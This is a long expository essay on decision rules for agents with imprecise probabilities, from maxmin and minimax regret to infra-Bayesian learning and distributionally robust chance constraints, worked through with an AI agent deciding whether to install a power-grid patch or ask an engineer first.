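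Maximality can also permit an option that E-admissibility rules out. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. No bet on offer is better than the sure 2.35 across the whole range, so maximality permits it. But at every chance of heads in the range, at least one of the first two bets is better, so the sure 2.35 is not E-admissible.

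E-admissibility seems to give the better answer in this case if the agent can randomise. The agent can take the bet on tails with probability one fifth and the bet that pays 3 or 2 with probability four fifths. Its expected payoff is then 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than the guaranteed 2.35.

None of these rules favours known odds. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, they permit both the choices people usually make and the opposite ones. An agent that should always prefer known odds needs a stricter rule, such as choosing the action with the best worst case.

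### When several actions are permitted

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that credal sets lead to paralysis. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that one reason for using credal sets was to represent options as incomparable. Incomparability differs from indifference. If the saving from the patch doubled to 2, an agent that had been indifferent between ACT and ABSTAIN would install it, but an agent that had found them incomparable would remain undecided, because ACT would still be worth −48 under model C. Elga has argued that no plausible decision rule works with credal sets. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* tries to answer this challenge.

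Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who accepted that rational people can lack definite probabilities, wrote "I see decision theory as silent" about cases in which members of the set rank the options differently. This may be an acceptable view of what rationality requires, but it gives software no way to choose. Permissive rules such as maximality are therefore not a safeguard by themselves. An agent that follows maximality and settles open cases by taking the fastest option would install the patch without breaking any rule, even though its own credal set includes a 1 in 100 chance of a long blackout.

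A designer could still use the disagreement as a signal by adding a second rule, under which the agent falls back on ABSTAIN or ASK whenever the members of its credal set disagree about ACT. ASK is an especially good fallback in this example because it is worth only 0.1 less than the best action whichever model is right, whereas ABSTAIN can fall short by 0.995 and ACT by 49. The rule would not apply to the patch with a worst loss of 5, so the agent would not bother the engineer about every small decision.

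For such a fallback, someone has to decide which action is safe and how wide to make the credal set, because the set can't determine either. It must not be too wide. If it included every weighting, the agent would keep asking about the patch no matter how many harmless records it saw.

If ASK is the best option for every reasonable weight, a Bayesian and an agent with a credal set will both choose it. If the best option depends on the weight, the Bayesian picks one weight and acts on it, while the agent with a credal set treats the matter as unsettled. Handing the decision to a person makes most sense if that person knows more than the agent or has the right to decide.

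### Missing probability in an idealised agent

An agent's probabilities can also be incomplete. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every environment that a certain broad class of computer programs can describe, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Some of these programs eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so the probabilities of everything AIXI might observe next can add up to less than 1.

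Earlier work treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and gets no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating it as total ignorance about what happens next. Their credal set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as AIXI does, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation.

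They value actions with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that works even when probabilities do not add up to 1. For a payoff *f* that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(*f* ≥ *b*) d*b*

where ν(*f* ≥ *b*) is the probability that the payoff is at least *b*. Suppose the agent's next observation will be worth either 10, with a probability of 0.5, or 4, with a probability of 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. The agent is sure of at least 4 and has a probability of 0.5 of getting another 6, so the integral is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. Giving the missing 0.2 to the worse observation produces the same answer. In their setting, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected value over the credal set, so an agent that maximises it follows the worst-case rule. If the missing 0.2 were a chance of death, and death were worth 0, the value would be 6.2.

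Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value if there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative, one is zero, and later rewards count for less so that the total stays finite. The worst continuation is then zero reward forever, which has the same value as death.

They also prove that a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below, with lower bounds that keep improving. The agent's utility must be never negative and continuous, which roughly means that the distant future matters less and less. A program must also be able to approximate the utility and the agent's beliefs from below. The usual value can't always be approximated this way if some rewards are negative and missing probability counts as the chance of death.

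Whether missing probability is interpreted as death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction each time. Later rewards count for progressively less. If missing probability means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation the agent considers still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because that is the smallest reward in the environment. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. A worst-case rule does not protect against a catastrophe that is missing from the agent's list of outcomes.

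Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They add that treating missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism, and that an agent might instead rescale its probabilities so they sum to 1.

### Incomplete preferences in the people an AI serves

Even when people know the odds, conflicting goals can leave them unable to rank two options. An engineer may care about both saving money and reliability without having decided how much reliability a given saving is worth. Benavoli and colleagues, who redesigned the off-switch game, represent such a person with several utility functions. One of their choice rules drops an option if another is better on every utility function, and a second rule keeps any option that is best on at least one. These rules correspond to maximality and E-admissibility, with utility functions in place of probability distributions.

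Benavoli and colleagues object to forcing people to choose. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually ask which of two answers is better and do not let people say that the answers are incomparable. Suppose a rational person has two utilities and settles each forced choice by weighting them, and the weights vary slightly between occasions, following a beta distribution with little spread. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will look to a robot like someone who makes random mistakes, especially when the utilities conflict. They had earlier shown that a robot that is certain what the person wants never defers to someone who seems to make mistakes.

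Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people say that neither option is better. In a small demonstration, a program recovered two hidden utilities from 100 such choices among 60 options. They also prove a version of the off-switch result for several utilities, in which no other action is better on every utility than deferring to a rational human. They assume that the human keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. The result does not require the robot to defer, since other actions may be permitted too.

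The robot in this work still uses a single probability distribution for what the human wants. Benavoli and colleagues respond to critics who think it should use a set of distributions by arguing that ordinary Bayesian learning is enough to learn incomplete preferences. Their argument is therefore about conflicting goals and does not settle whether an agent should keep a credal set over models A, B and C.

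They explain that their result holds when one action is strictly better than the other, and that otherwise the robot stays undecided and does nothing. This restriction matters. Suppose a change is equally likely to raise savings by 10 and lower reliability by 1, or to raise reliability by 10 and lower savings by 1. The human would keep the status quo in either case, because neither outcome is better on both measures. But the expected gain is 4.5 in both savings and reliability, so a robot that averaged over its own uncertainty would prefer to make the change without asking.

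## Choosing the action with the best worst case

An agent with a credal set can find the lowest expected utility the set allows for each action, then choose the action for which that figure is highest. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended a similar rule in 1950 for cases in which no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. If the agent at the utility company admits every weighting of its three models, under this rule it will leave the patch alone without asking the engineer.

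### What the rule recommends

Maxmin expected utility gives an action *f* the value

V(*f*) = min over P in *C* of E_P[u(*f*)]

where *C* is the credal set, u is the agent's utility and E_P is the expected value under the distribution P. The agent chooses the action for which V is highest.

With every weighting admitted, V is −49 for ACT, −0.1 for ASK and 0 for ABSTAIN, so the agent abstains. ASK scores below ABSTAIN only because of the fee. Under model C, the agent would pay 0.1 to learn that it should leave the patch alone, and so end up 0.1 worse off than if it had abstained. To avoid that loss, it gives up a gain of 0.895 under model A. It would make the same choice for any fee above zero.

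The agent chooses differently when the set is narrower. Suppose the weight on model C has an upper limit and the weights on A and B stay in a ratio of ten to one. ACT and ASK both do worst when C has the most weight the set allows, so the agent makes the same choice as a Bayesian who gives C that weight. With the earlier range of 0.001 to 0.05, it asks the engineer. The rule is extremely cautious in this example mostly because the original set is so wide.

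Maxmin differs more sharply from the Bayesian approach when different actions do badly under different distributions. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, a bet on red has an expected payoff of $33 whatever the proportions of black and yellow, but a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on red or yellow is worth at least $33, and a bet on black or yellow is always worth $67. An agent that compares these minimums bets on red rather than black, and on black or yellow rather than red or yellow, as most people do.

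### The axioms behind it

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) shows which preferences lead to this rule. In its setting, an action gives the agent a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. The agent can mix two actions in known proportions, as if a coin with known odds decided which one took effect.

Four of the axioms are fairly standard. The agent's ranking is complete and transitive, as in Savage's theory. If one action is at least as good as another in every state, the agent likes it at least as much overall. The agent is not indifferent between all actions. Its preferences are continuous, so it cannot regard any outcome as so bad that no gain could justify even the tiniest chance of it. Someone who regards a catastrophe that way would reject both maxmin and ordinary expected value.

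The other two axioms replace the usual independence axiom, under which mixing two actions with the same third action never changes which of them the agent prefers. Suppose a player is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from Ellsberg's Urn I, where the proportions are unknown. Mixing each bet equally with a bet on black leaves the black bet unchanged but turns the red bet into a guaranteed 50 per cent chance of winning. The player may well prefer this hedge to the bet on black.

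- Certainty independence keeps the old requirement only when the third action gives the same lottery in every state, so that it can't act as a hedge.
- Uncertainty aversion requires that if the agent is indifferent between two actions, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. They first assign each action the value of a guaranteed lottery that the agent finds equally good. By certainty independence, halving every payoff halves this value, and adding a fixed amount to every payoff adds that amount to the value. By uncertainty aversion, the value of two actions' combined payoffs is at least the sum of their separate values, because one action may do well where the other does badly. If the agent used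 a single distribution, the value of the combined payoffs would always equal the sum. They then show that any valuation with these properties is the lowest of a set of expected values.

The set is unique, but these axioms do not determine how wide it should be, just as Savage's do not determine which probabilities an agent should have. An agent that gave model C a weight of exactly 0.01 would also satisfy these axioms, because the set can contain just one distribution.

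In 1961, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that it is irrational to prefer the urn with known proportions of red and black balls to Urn I, whose proportions are unknown. A player who draws from Urn I can flip a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, and will then have a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever the proportions are. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, accept the force of this argument for urns, but reply that it relies on the symmetry between red and black. They quote Schmeidler's remark that "Real life is not about balls and urns."

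The patch has no such symmetry. A coin cannot help the agent because none of its options gains when ACT does badly.

### Giving some weight to the best case

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951, which economists now call alpha-maxmin. It averages an action's lowest and highest expected values:

V(*f*) = α × min E_P[u(*f*)] + (1 − α) × max E_P[u(*f*)]

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures pessimism. Setting α to 1 gives maxmin. Ghirardato and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, give axioms for this rule as a special case of a more general model.

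If the agent allows every weighting of the models and sets α to one half, ACT is worth −24, ASK about 0.40 and ABSTAIN 0. The agent asks the engineer at any α between about 0.002 and 0.90. It therefore needs only slight optimism to ask rather than abstain, but it would have to be extremely optimistic to install the patch without asking.

Alpha-maxmin ignores everything between the two extremes. In this example, it evaluates ACT and ASK as though model A had a weight of 1 − α, model C had a weight of α, and model B did not exist. Evidence about B, or evidence that C was very unlikely, would make no difference unless it led the agent to remove some weightings from the set.

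### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Maxmin also makes it hard to tell an agent's caution from its beliefs. If one agent allows a weight of up to 0.05 on model C and another allows only 0.02, they may have read the evidence differently, or one may dislike ambiguity more. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, point out that a designer could avoid this by using the set of weights to represent only beliefs, but the agent would then always have the most pessimistic attitude to ambiguity.

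Their alternative gives each model a weight and represents the agent's attitude with a separate function, φ:

V(*f*) = Σ μ_m × φ(E_m[u(*f*)])

Here μ_m is the weight on model *m*, and E_m is the expected value under that model. If φ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, a loss in expected value under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another. Klibanoff and colleagues describe someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain expert is the best informed, but wants to be more careful with this guess than with a lottery known to have 20 per cent odds.

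They prove that if adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes the agent's ranking, φ must be either a straight line or an exponential. For an ambiguity-averse agent, it must be −(1/*a*) × e^(−*a*x), where *a* is a positive number that measures ambiguity aversion. Converting the result back to the original scale of value gives

value = −(1/*a*) × ln(Σ μ_m × e^(−*a*V_m))

where V_m is the action's expected value under model *m*. With the weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the results are as follows.

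| *a* | Value of ACT | Value of ASK | Effective weight on model C when judging ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 0.45 | 0.84 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | −8.1 | 0.84 | 60% |
| 1 | −44.4 | 0.82 | almost 100% |

The last column uses a formula from Heal and Millner. They show that an ambiguity-averse agent considering a small change to a policy will act as though the models under which it does badly were more likely. At *a* = 0.1, the agent would judge a small change to the patch as though model C had a 60 per cent weight.

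If nobody is there to ask, the agent installs the patch when *a* is below about 0.024 and abstains when *a* is higher. Choosing a value for *a* is no easier to justify than choosing a weight on model C, and perhaps harder, because records of past patches give no evidence about how much the agent should dislike ambiguity. The value also depends on the unit used to measure payoffs. If the unit were half as large, *a* would have to be halved to produce the same choices.

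If the engineer is available, the exact value of *a* hardly matters, because the agent prefers asking to abstaining until *a* reaches about 46. At *a* = 0.1, it would give up as much as 0.94 for the engineer's answer, nearly twice the Bayesian's limit of 0.49. Klibanoff and colleagues show that the smooth rule approaches maxmin as ambiguity aversion grows without limit, so maxmin's refusal to give up anything for an answer is the extreme case.

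Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, argues that the rule's foundations are problematic and disputes that it separates ambiguity from the agent's attitude to it. Any such separation involves preferences over bets on which model is right. This is a difficulty because often nobody can settle such bets, although the engineer could settle one about the patch.

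### Penalising pessimistic weights

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a similar rule from control engineering, where designers want a system to work even if their model of it is slightly wrong. The agent starts with its best weights and imagines an opponent who changes them to make its action look bad. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates several games of this kind to maxmin expected utility.

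A maxmin agent limits its opponent to a fixed set of distributions, but within the set every distribution is free. With what economists call multiplier preferences, the opponent can choose other weights but pays a penalty for moving away from the original ones. As *Multiplier Preferences*, a textbook draft, puts the contrast, maxmin uses a hard constraint and multiplier preferences a soft penalty. For the three models, the rule is

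V(*f*) = min over π of [Σ π_m × V_m + θ × Σ π_m × ln(π_m / μ_m)]

where μ_m are the original weights and π_m are the opponent's. The last sum is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new weights are from the old. A low θ makes pessimism cheap, while a very high θ leaves the agent close to a Bayesian.

If the agent considered ACT at θ = 10, the opponent would raise the weight on model C from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent. The expected value would then be −29.0, and adding the opponent's penalty of 20.9 would make ACT worth −8.1. The smooth rule gives the same value at *a* = 0.1, because solving the minimisation produces the same exponential formula with *a* = 1/θ.

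Both rules make the agent less cautious when the stakes are smaller, which fits Ellsberg's cautious chooser, who relied on the best estimate in small matters. But this reduced caution can be dangerous if someone splits a large decision into small ones. Suppose the agent could install the patch in five stages, each with a fifth of the gain and a fifth of the possible loss. At θ = 10, with nobody to ask, it would refuse to install the whole patch at once. But it would value each stage, considered separately, at about 0.02, so it could approve all five. Maxmin avoids this problem because it satisfies certainty independence, so dividing all the payoffs by five never changes its ranking of the options.

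Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), connect multiplier preferences with variational preferences, a broader class whose axioms relax certainty independence. They also distinguish doubt about the weights on the models from doubt about the models themselves. The calculation above covers only doubt about the weights, since the opponent could raise the weight on model C but could not change C's 1 in 100 chance of disaster.

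An agent that distrusts its models would let the opponent change the chance of disaster within each one. With θ still at 10, ACT would then be worth about −4,860 under model A and −4,950 under model C. The possible loss is so large compared with θ that the opponent would make disaster almost certain, even under the safest model. Raising θ to 100 would lead an agent that doubted only the weights to install the patch, but for an agent that doubted the models, ACT would still be worth about −3,600 under model A. A designer therefore cannot use one value of θ for both kinds of doubt.

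### Minimax regret

Savage suggested judging actions by regret, which is how far an action falls short of the best available action in the same circumstances. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0 | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| ABSTAIN | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 |
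| ASK | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The regret-minimising agent asks the engineer, although it gives the models no weights and considers the same worst cases as the maxmin agent. The maxmin agent treats the fee as a loss compared with doing nothing. The regret-minimising agent also counts the saving it would miss by doing nothing, so it would pay a fee of up to 0.995. Minimising regret seems a better fit when doing nothing can also cause losses, but it ignores how likely the models are, so the agent would pay the same fee even if model C were almost impossible.

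When the agent has nobody to ask and cannot randomise, it abstains. If it can randomise, it would install the patch with a probability of about 2 per cent, which lowers its largest regret from 0.995 to 0.975. That reduction is a poor reason to gamble on an irreversible change to a power grid.

Regret also depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the agent could also order an immediate rebuild of the backup system, which would gain 2 under model C but lose 10 under A or B. This option would expire before the engineer could answer. The agent would reject it, since its regret could be almost 11. But the option raises the best possible result under C from 0 to 2, so the largest regret becomes 2 for ABSTAIN and 2.1 for ASK. Adding an option the agent rejects therefore makes it abstain instead of asking. This can't happen with maxmin, which values each action separately from the alternatives.

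### Learning while planning for the worst

An agent that makes many decisions can learn which of its pessimistic assumptions are justified. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed from 2020 onwards, combines maxmin with learning. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. The physical world is far more complicated than any agent in it, so an agent's list of such hypotheses probably won't include the true one. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. One hypothesis for the patch might be that newer controllers fail at most once in 10,000 installations, with no claim about older ones.

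*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) represents each hypothesis as a rule that assigns every action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The true distribution can be any in the set, and it can change each time in response to what the agent has done. The paper's example is a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects move but can only narrow down how people will behave.

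Their measure of regret differs from Savage's. They compare the agent's total reward with the highest average reward that it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Over T rounds, the regret is

T × (best guaranteed reward per round) − (expected total reward)

in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since each may describe a different part of the world. An agent with low regret on all of them will earn, on average, about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or more. It can therefore do well in a friendly environment without having to assume that the environment is friendly.

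Appel and Kosoy prove limits on this regret for several kinds of problem. For tasks that the agent repeats in T episodes, each with H steps, S possible states and A possible actions, regret grows no faster than H × √(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. These results limit how much experience an agent needs, but Appel and Kosoy do not provide an efficient algorithm for computing its actions. A low average over many episodes also does not rule out a disastrous first mistake, which could black out a region for weeks.

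In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems. The agent can average over hypotheses when it has reasonable weights for them, take the worst case when it does not, or combine the two. Its update rule also tracks value from possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, which is meant to keep its plans consistent over time. When given a single distribution and no ambiguity, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

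Aryal and colleagues then tested it on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, or "arms", with uncertain rewards. One arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change every round in unknown ways. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. In the worst case, it outperformed Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. But as they acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

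### The trap-bandit experiment

A second bandit problem from Aryal and colleagues is closer to the question of catastrophe. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. These are the only rewards in a safe world, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The published regret figures imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the trap had a 1 in 100 chance of giving this reward each time the agent chose it. In the risky world, choosing the trapped arm is therefore worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, compared with 0.3 for the other arm.

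The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave a reward more often, but planned for the worst case on whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. Greedy Bayesian agents always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acting as if it were true. Regret here is the expected shortfall in reward compared with the best policy for an agent that knows everything about its world.

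| Agent | Its prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **99% of worlds risky** | | | | |
| Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
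| **1% of worlds risky** | | | | |
| Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior, without being told how common risky worlds were. Its median regret was 9.6, which is the regret from choosing the trapped arm once. The Bayesian agents with the wrong prior kept choosing the trapped arm, and about 65 per cent of them suffered a catastrophe; Thompson sampling barely helped.

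In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it do much worse than the greedy Bayesian. Its regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds, whereas the Bayesian typically chose it once. The medians don't reflect the rare risky worlds, in which a Bayesian with this prior does very badly. But a regret of about 600 in one run out of 100 adds only about 6 to the Bayesian's average, which was still much better than the infra-Bayesian agent's, unless −1,000 understates how bad the catastrophe is.

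The size of the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior was. A Bayesian that knows which arm pays more often, but not whether it is trapped, expects 0.7 − 10*q* from that arm, where *q* is the probability of a risky world. This is below 0.3 whenever *q* is above 0.04, so a Bayesian that started with *q* at 0.5, or even 0.1, would have had good reason to avoid the trap. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 0.99 and 0.01, not how the agents compare when the prior is moderately wrong.

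The infra-Bayesian agent also started with a description of the danger, because its designers had included the risky world, where the trap is on the higher-reward arm, among its hypotheses. The experiment did not test whether the agent would avoid a danger missing from its hypotheses, such as the tampered patch.

The experiment, with two arms and two kinds of world, shows that a worst-case agent can learn which arm gives a reward more often without assigning a probability to the trap. It is much weaker evidence about agents that do real work. Aryal and colleagues' implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which one choice does not affect the next, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their agents also had no equivalent of the engineer. An agent that could have given up a small amount of reward to find out whether the world was safe might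 have avoided both the catastrophes and most of the lost reward, if its decision rule allowed this.

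## Capping the chance of harm across every plausible distribution

An agent that limits the probability of harm treats safety as a constraint, so no gain can justify exceeding the limit, as a large enough gain could if the agent only weighed harms against benefits. If the agent at the utility caps the chance of a blackout at 1 in 1,000 under every weighting of its three models, it can't install the patch outright, but it can ask the engineer.

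### The ordinary cap and the robust one

A chance constraint allows an action only if

P(harm | action) ≤ ε

where ε is the cap. With the original weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the chance of disaster from ACT is 0.00011, well below a cap of 0.001. But this test is only as good as the weights. The distributionally robust form requires the cap to hold for every distribution that the agent considers plausible:

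sup over Q in *U* of Q(harm | action) ≤ ε

Here *U* is the ambiguity set, and "sup" is the highest probability of harm under any distribution in *U*. If *U* includes every weighting of the models, the highest probability for ACT is model C's 1 in 100, ten times the cap.

| Action | Chance of disaster, original weights | Highest chance across *U* | Meets the robust cap? | Expected value, original weights |
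|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.00011 | 0.01 | No | 0.45 |
| ASK | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | Yes | 0.84 |
| ABSTAIN | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |

ASK passes because the agent would install the patch only after learning that model A or B was right. The agent then ranks the actions that passed, usually by expected value under the nominal distribution, its best single estimate. ASK ranks highest, so the agent asks the engineer. A maxmin agent with the same set of weightings abstained because it counted the 0.1 fee in its worst case. The capped agent applies the worst case only to the chance of a blackout, so the small fee doesn't stop it from asking.

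AI researchers often use a weaker condition, which limits the average amount of harm. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, compare the three. If Z is the total harm over some period and d is the amount that the designer will tolerate, then:

- an expectation constraint requires the average of Z to be at most d
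- a chance constraint requires the probability that Z exceeds d to be at most ε
- a robust chance constraint requires the same for every distribution in the ambiguity set.

A system's average harm can be low even if it causes rare disasters. A system that does no harm for 99 weeks and 100 units of harm in the next averages 1 unit a week.

The agent could build its ambiguity set from its posterior over rival theories. More often, designers start from one nominal distribution and include every distribution within a certain distance, or radius, of it. The result depends heavily on how they measure distance.

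### How each set treats a small probability

Suppose the engineer has confirmed model B, but the agent doesn't fully trust that model's figure of 1 in 10,000.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. With a radius of 0.01, a nominal chance of disaster of 0.0001 could be as high as 0.0101, or 1.01 per cent. This is about 100 times the nominal figure, and nearly all of it comes from the radius. Capping the worst-case chance at ε is therefore equivalent to capping the nominal chance at ε minus the radius. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) gives the same result but subtracts half the radius, because it defines the distance as twice the value used here. If the radius is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the cap on the nominal chance is negative, so no action can pass.

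The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also served as the penalty in multiplier preferences, depends on the ratio between probabilities. If the nominal chance of disaster is *p*, a set of radius *r* allows any chance *q* for which

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ *r*

For *p* = 0.0001 and *r* = 0.01, the highest *q* is about 0.38 per cent. This is lower than the total variation figure, but that does not show that one set is more cautious, because a radius of 0.01 represents a different amount of doubt in each case.

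This robust cap is also equivalent to an ordinary cap with a stricter limit, a result that *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) credits to Hu and Hong (2013). For example, keeping the worst case below 1 in 1,000 at a radius of 0.01 requires a nominal chance of disaster below about 1 in 60 million. The patch would exceed that limit even under model A, where its chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000,000.

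The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. In the formula above, an event with a nominal probability of zero stays at zero, because any other value makes the divergence infinite. That is reasonable if the event is impossible, but dangerous if it was given a zero only because nobody has seen it happen yet. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, swap the two distributions for this reason. With the same radius of 0.01, the swapped version raises a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.05 per cent and a nominal probability of zero to about 1 per cent.

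Both distances treat disaster as an event that either happens or doesn't, but sometimes harm depends on a quantity that the agent can measure. Suppose a breaker must open within 100 milliseconds to isolate a fault, and its opening time has a mean of 40 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 2. If the times follow a normal distribution, a cap of 1 in 1,000 requires the limit to be at least about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, or 46 milliseconds, so the breaker passes easily.

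A moment set includes every distribution with a given mean and variance. Cantelli's inequality puts the chance of being at least *k* standard deviations above the mean at no more than

1 / (1 + *k*²)

To bring this down to 0.001, *k* must be about 31.6, which requires a limit of at least 103 milliseconds, so the same breaker fails. The worst distribution puts a probability of 0.001 on one point far above the mean and the rest just below the mean. Few breakers would behave like that, but one that did could have the same mean and variance. *Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025), a paper on how groups of agents explore, also allows for errors in the estimated mean and variance, which widens the set of distributions further.

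*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) points out that constraints based on moments can stay far from the ordinary chance constraint even when there is plenty of data. An agent that knew the mean and variance exactly would still have to consider every distribution with that mean and variance.

The Wasserstein distance depends on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The 2-Wasserstein version uses the root mean square of the distances moved. Suppose the agent predicts that the breaker will open in exactly 40 milliseconds and sets a radius of 2 milliseconds. Moving some probability *m* by 60 milliseconds, to the 100-millisecond limit, gives a distance of 60√*m*, which is within the radius as long as *m* is at most 1 in 900. The chance of reaching the limit could therefore be as high as 1 in 900, which is slightly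 above the cap.

A Wasserstein set therefore allows small errors to be much more likely than large ones, while a total variation set does not. This makes sense for opening times or the positions of cars. It is less useful for the patch as a whole, because there is no obvious distance between a region with power and one without. If the only outcomes are "blackout" and "no blackout" and the designer sets the distance between them at 1, the ordinary Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

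### Conditional value-at-risk

Chance constraints are often hard to optimise, because a small change in a plan can move an outcome across the limit. Many planners instead use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the breaker, let the excess be its opening time minus 100 milliseconds. With a cap of 1 in 1,000, the CVaR constraint requires the average excess over the worst 1 in 1,000 cases to be zero or less. If the breaker were late in more than 1 in 1,000 cases, all of those worst cases would have a positive excess, and so would their average. Any plan that meets the CVaR constraint therefore also meets the chance constraint.

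Meeting the cap does not guarantee passing the CVaR test. Suppose the breaker had a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening 1,000 milliseconds late and otherwise opened 50 milliseconds early. It would meet the cap, but the average excess over the worst 0.1 per cent would be 475 milliseconds, so it would fail the CVaR test. This added strictness is a fault only if the size of the excess doesn't matter. Rahaman, Kumari and Hota (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information*, count it as an advantage, because CVaR keeps violations small as well as rare.

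A robust CVaR constraint was tested on a simulated car that had to avoid other vehicles. The training data came from vehicles that tried to avoid a collision, but in some tests the other vehicles did not try to avoid one, or even provoked it. With a larger ambiguity set, the car kept a greater distance and the planner needed more computing time.

For a drone or robot whose safe region has a straight boundary, the robust CVaR constraint takes a simple form. If the nominal prediction is a single point, the predicted position must be at least

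*r* / √ε

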